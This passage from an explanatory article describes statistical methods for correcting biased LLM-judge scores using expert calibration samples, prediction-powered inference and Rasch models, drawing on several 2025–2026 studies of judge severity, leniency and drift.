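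On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened Gemma's deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Calibrating on each model separately brought the estimated difference close to zero, but its interval was more than 100 points wide.

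Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with an interval for the difference. But a small difference in J does not guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Correcting an average score

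For graded scores, a more general method called prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly:

corrected mean = judge's mean for all outputs + mean of (expert's score − judge's score) in the calibration sample

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 hypotheses an average matched score of 3.1. Experts score 50 of them, chosen at random, and average 1.1 points lower than the judge on the same 50. The developer can then correct the mean to 3.1 − 1.1 = 2.0 without knowing why the judge scores too high. If the differences between judge and expert scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval is about 2.0 ± 0.3.

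The sample has to be random. Suppose the experts instead score the 50 hypotheses that the judge scored highest, and the judge's average for these is 4.6 while the experts' is 2.6. The difference is now 2 points, and the corrected mean falls to 1.1. Of those 2 points, 0.9 come from the selection effect and don't apply to the other 950 hypotheses, so the correction is 0.9 points too large.

The chemistry study's expert scores have this flaw. In the harder experiment, GPT-4o's average for all scored hypotheses was 2.56, and subtracting the 1.96-point gap gives an estimated expert average of 0.6. If GPT-4o's reliability was 0.5, selection accounts for 0.73 points of that gap, and a better estimate would be 1.3.

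A random sample from a different set of outputs can also mislead. Suppose the judge that accepts 90% of real matches and rejects 70% of the others is calibrated on an older set in which half the hypotheses match. It passes 60% of that set, which is 10 points too many. If the true rate in the new set is 20%, the judge reports 42%, and subtracting 10 points gives 32%. The pass-rate formula would still give 20%, because it requires stable error rates but not the same mix of good and bad outputs. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Fiedler, however, found that error rates are often unstable and got better results by calibrating each system separately with prediction-powered inference. In the biology test, that method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

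Lee and colleagues also extend their formula to graded scores, using a table that shows, for each correct score, how often the judge gives each possible score. In a simulation with six levels and 200 labelled items, the judge gave one of the middle scores to 312 items when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced the count to 265. The matched score also has six levels, so its table would have 36 entries. To fill it in, experts would need to rate enough examples of every level, and perfect 5s may be too rare.

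### How much a judge adds to the experts' ratings

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less influence when its scores are a poor guide to the experts':

corrected mean = experts' mean in the sample + weight × (judge's mean for all outputs − judge's mean in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the same result as the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With a well-chosen weight, n expert ratings out of N outputs are worth roughly this many:

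effective number of ratings = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. If ρ² is 0.4, combining the judge's scores with expert ratings of 50 hypotheses out of 1,000 gives about the same precision as 81 expert ratings alone. In Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists, the correlation never exceeded 0.35 on any quality. With a correlation of 0.35, the 50 ratings are equivalent to about 57, so the judge would save the experts about seven ratings.

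*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) gives these formulas and introduces evalstats, a free Python package for analysing judge scores. The package corrects averages and nine common significance tests. It does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 expert labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. If ρ² is below about 0.2, Arawjo advises against using the judge. Developers should tune the judge's prompt on separate data, because a judge tuned on the calibration sample will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere.

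### High agreement and false findings

Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people, then run significance tests on its uncorrected scores. Arawjo simulated this with judges that had various biases. On rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The risk fell to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but with an agreement of 0.81, the tests still found a false difference about 37% of the time.

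A judge that agrees better with people can still make a small bias look like a real difference between two groups. A likely reason is that a significance test compares the difference between the groups with the random variation in the scores. Random errors can hide a judge's slight bias towards one group, but a more precise judge has smaller random errors, so the test is more likely to detect the bias.

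Arawjo also tested this on real data, 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six models scored each essay, and their average agreed with trained raters at 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The models overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a 1-to-5 scale and slightly underrated those about distance learning.

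After a correction based on 30 expert-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of essays, and 5% of them gave a significant result, the rate expected when there is no real difference.

A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt made an AI system's feedback better but shorter, and the judge gave longer answers higher scores. It scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, out of 25. Correcting the scores with fifteen expert ratings of each version gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5. The judge's agreement with the expert was 0.83, so an ordinary validation check would have found nothing wrong.

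### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on a large set of yes-or-no verdicts. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same fourteen then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models. For five of the six, this took an estimated 200 hours.

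Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This problem was hard to see from accuracy alone, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid and a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

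The judges were lenient overall, but the largest single error was an underestimate. One judge passed 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, when 92.8% was valid.

Jain and colleagues first tried combining the verdicts by vote. With a simple majority, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by up to 14.8 points across the six models. Much of this error came from missing or badly formatted verdicts, and repairing them reduced the maximum error to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the fourteen judges call it invalid, reduced it further to 2.8 points. They needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best number.

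The veto still rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. Its estimates were close because it also wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, and with so little invalid feedback in the set, the errors nearly cancelled out. If only 10% of the outputs had been valid, the same error rates would have given a pass rate of about 72%. No voting rule based on these verdicts could have caught all the invalid feedback, since about a quarter of it was accepted by all fourteen judges.

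Their other method was a regression, which fits the pass-rate formula to all the judges and models at once, using the 196 pass rates that the judges gave the models. It has 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback for each of the fourteen models, plus a true positive and a true negative rate for each of the fourteen judges. The regression finds the values that best reproduce the pass rates while staying close to the experts' results for the models they have labelled.

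Without expert labels, the regression's maximum error was 15.8 points, because lenient judges and excellent models produce much the same pass rates. With labels for one model, it did about as well as the best vote. Labels for five models cut the maximum error to 1.2 points.

That last figure reflects a real but modest gain. Five of the six labelled models were used for calibration, which left only one to predict, so the "maximum" is the error for a single model, averaged over the six ways of choosing it. The six models were also similar, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of their feedback valid. Predicting the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points, and the regression roughly halved that error. The regression also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

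### Separating severity from quality

When several people and models score the same outputs, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate how strict each of them is. Examiners have long used such models to adjust for strict and lenient markers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it in this form:

log(probability of score k ÷ probability of score k − 1) = quality − item difficulty − severity − threshold for k

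Each text has a quality and each rater has a severity. Item difficulty accounts for questions on which high scores are harder to earn, and the threshold accounts for the size of the step from one score to the next. If raters give only a matched score, there is only one item, so its difficulty can be set to 0.

Suppose a hypothesis has a quality of 1, the threshold for a 3 is also 1, and the average expert has a severity of 0. The right-hand side is then 0, so an average expert is equally likely to give a 2 or a 3. If a judge has a severity of −1, the right-hand side is 1, and the judge is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 3 as a 2. Fitting the model gives the severities that best match all the scores, but this only works if the raters have scored some of the same texts. If chemists scored only one system and the judge scored only another, we couldn't tell whether higher scores from the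 judge reflected leniency or a better system.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this model to audit twelve judges on 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not have known how strict it was.

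Eleven of the twelve judges were stricter than the human markers, by up to 189 points. On the English essays, every judge was stricter. These results are further evidence against the idea that judges are inherently lenient, although the Portuguese scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and little is known about their markers.

Sunkavalli then used a small sample of essays to estimate each judge's average difference from the human scores, and subtracted it from the judge's scores. The typical error for a single essay fell from 191 points to 167 with ten essays in the sample, and to 160 with a hundred. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from one strict judge. Correction with a hundred essays cut this to 10%, but the judge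 now passed another 16% that had a failing human score. The average can therefore be accurate after correction even though about a quarter of the pass-or-fail decisions are wrong.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found a similar limit with 17 small open models that scored 1,600 news summaries. They fitted one Rasch model to the human scores and another to the judges' scores to remove the effect of severity, but the two sets of quality estimates still correlated at only 0.37. The correlation was 0.69 when they kept only the expert raters and the larger judges. The judges' scores were most erratic on whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people's scores were most erratic on coherence.

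### When the bias is not the same everywhere

A bias that is the same for every output doesn't affect rankings or differences between systems, so only claims about the level of the scores need correcting. With yes-or-no verdicts, constant error rates preserve the order of the systems but multiply every difference between them by J. A true lead of 10 points would look like 6 with the first judge in this section and 2 with the second.

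The matched score stops at 5, so a judge's bias can hardly be perfectly uniform. A judge that adds a point to every lower score can't add one to a 5, so hypotheses that deserve a 4 and a 5 would both get a 5. Two excellent systems could therefore seem equal when one is better.

A bias that varies between systems can reverse their order. If system A deserves 2.0 and system B deserves 2.4, a judge that overrates A by 1.5 points and B by 1.0 will put A ahead, 3.5 to 3.4. Subtracting the average bias from both leaves A ahead. Only separate calibration samples for A and B would correct the order.

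The gap in the chemistry study also varied, from 0.67 points in the easier experiment to 1.96 in the harder one. Subtracting the smaller gap from GPT-4o's mean best score in the harder experiment would still leave it about 1.3 points above the experts'. Finding the right papers seems to be a serious problem for the system going by the experts' scores, but hardly a problem going by GPT-4o's.

Audits of other tasks have found many such variations. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models rate how hateful social-media comments were. All nine gave higher ratings than a typical human rater, but the size of the difference depended on whom the comment was about. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level. Asking the questions in reverse order also made most of the models less likely to give high ratings. On two of Sunkavalli's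 four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite.

A calibration can also go out of date. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the scores for the same Portuguese essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that tracked its students across the change would have seen their scores drop sharply even if their writing had stayed the same. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest change needed about 100 essays.

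A developer therefore needs a calibration sample for each system and each version of the judge. At ten minutes per hypothesis, an expert would need 20 hours to rate 30 hypotheses from each of the four systems in the chemistry study. Rating 30 per system in each of the four fields of chemistry would take 80 hours. Both are far less than the 1,200 hours needed to score one full run by hand.

### Whose standard the correction adopts

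All these corrections move the judge's scores towards the experts' scale, whether or not the experts are right. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human ratings as the truth. If the chemists who rate a calibration sample fail to recognize an ammonia treatment as nitrogen doping, the correction will take away credit that the hypotheses deserve. A larger sample rated by the same chemists would only give a more precise estimate of their mistake.

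A Rasch model doesn't settle the question either, because it measures only raters' severity relative to one another. Researchers usually set the experts' severity to 0, but they could equally set the average judge's to 0. When Sunkavalli did so, the order of the judges and the 219-point spread stayed the same. The experts' severity can also drift between calibrations.

If the experts took marks off for unclear writing, the corrected score will reflect both coverage and clarity, even if the judge scored only coverage. To get a corrected score for relatedness, the experts in the calibration sample have to score only coverage, and someone has to settle the disputed links before calculating the average difference between the judge's and experts' scores.
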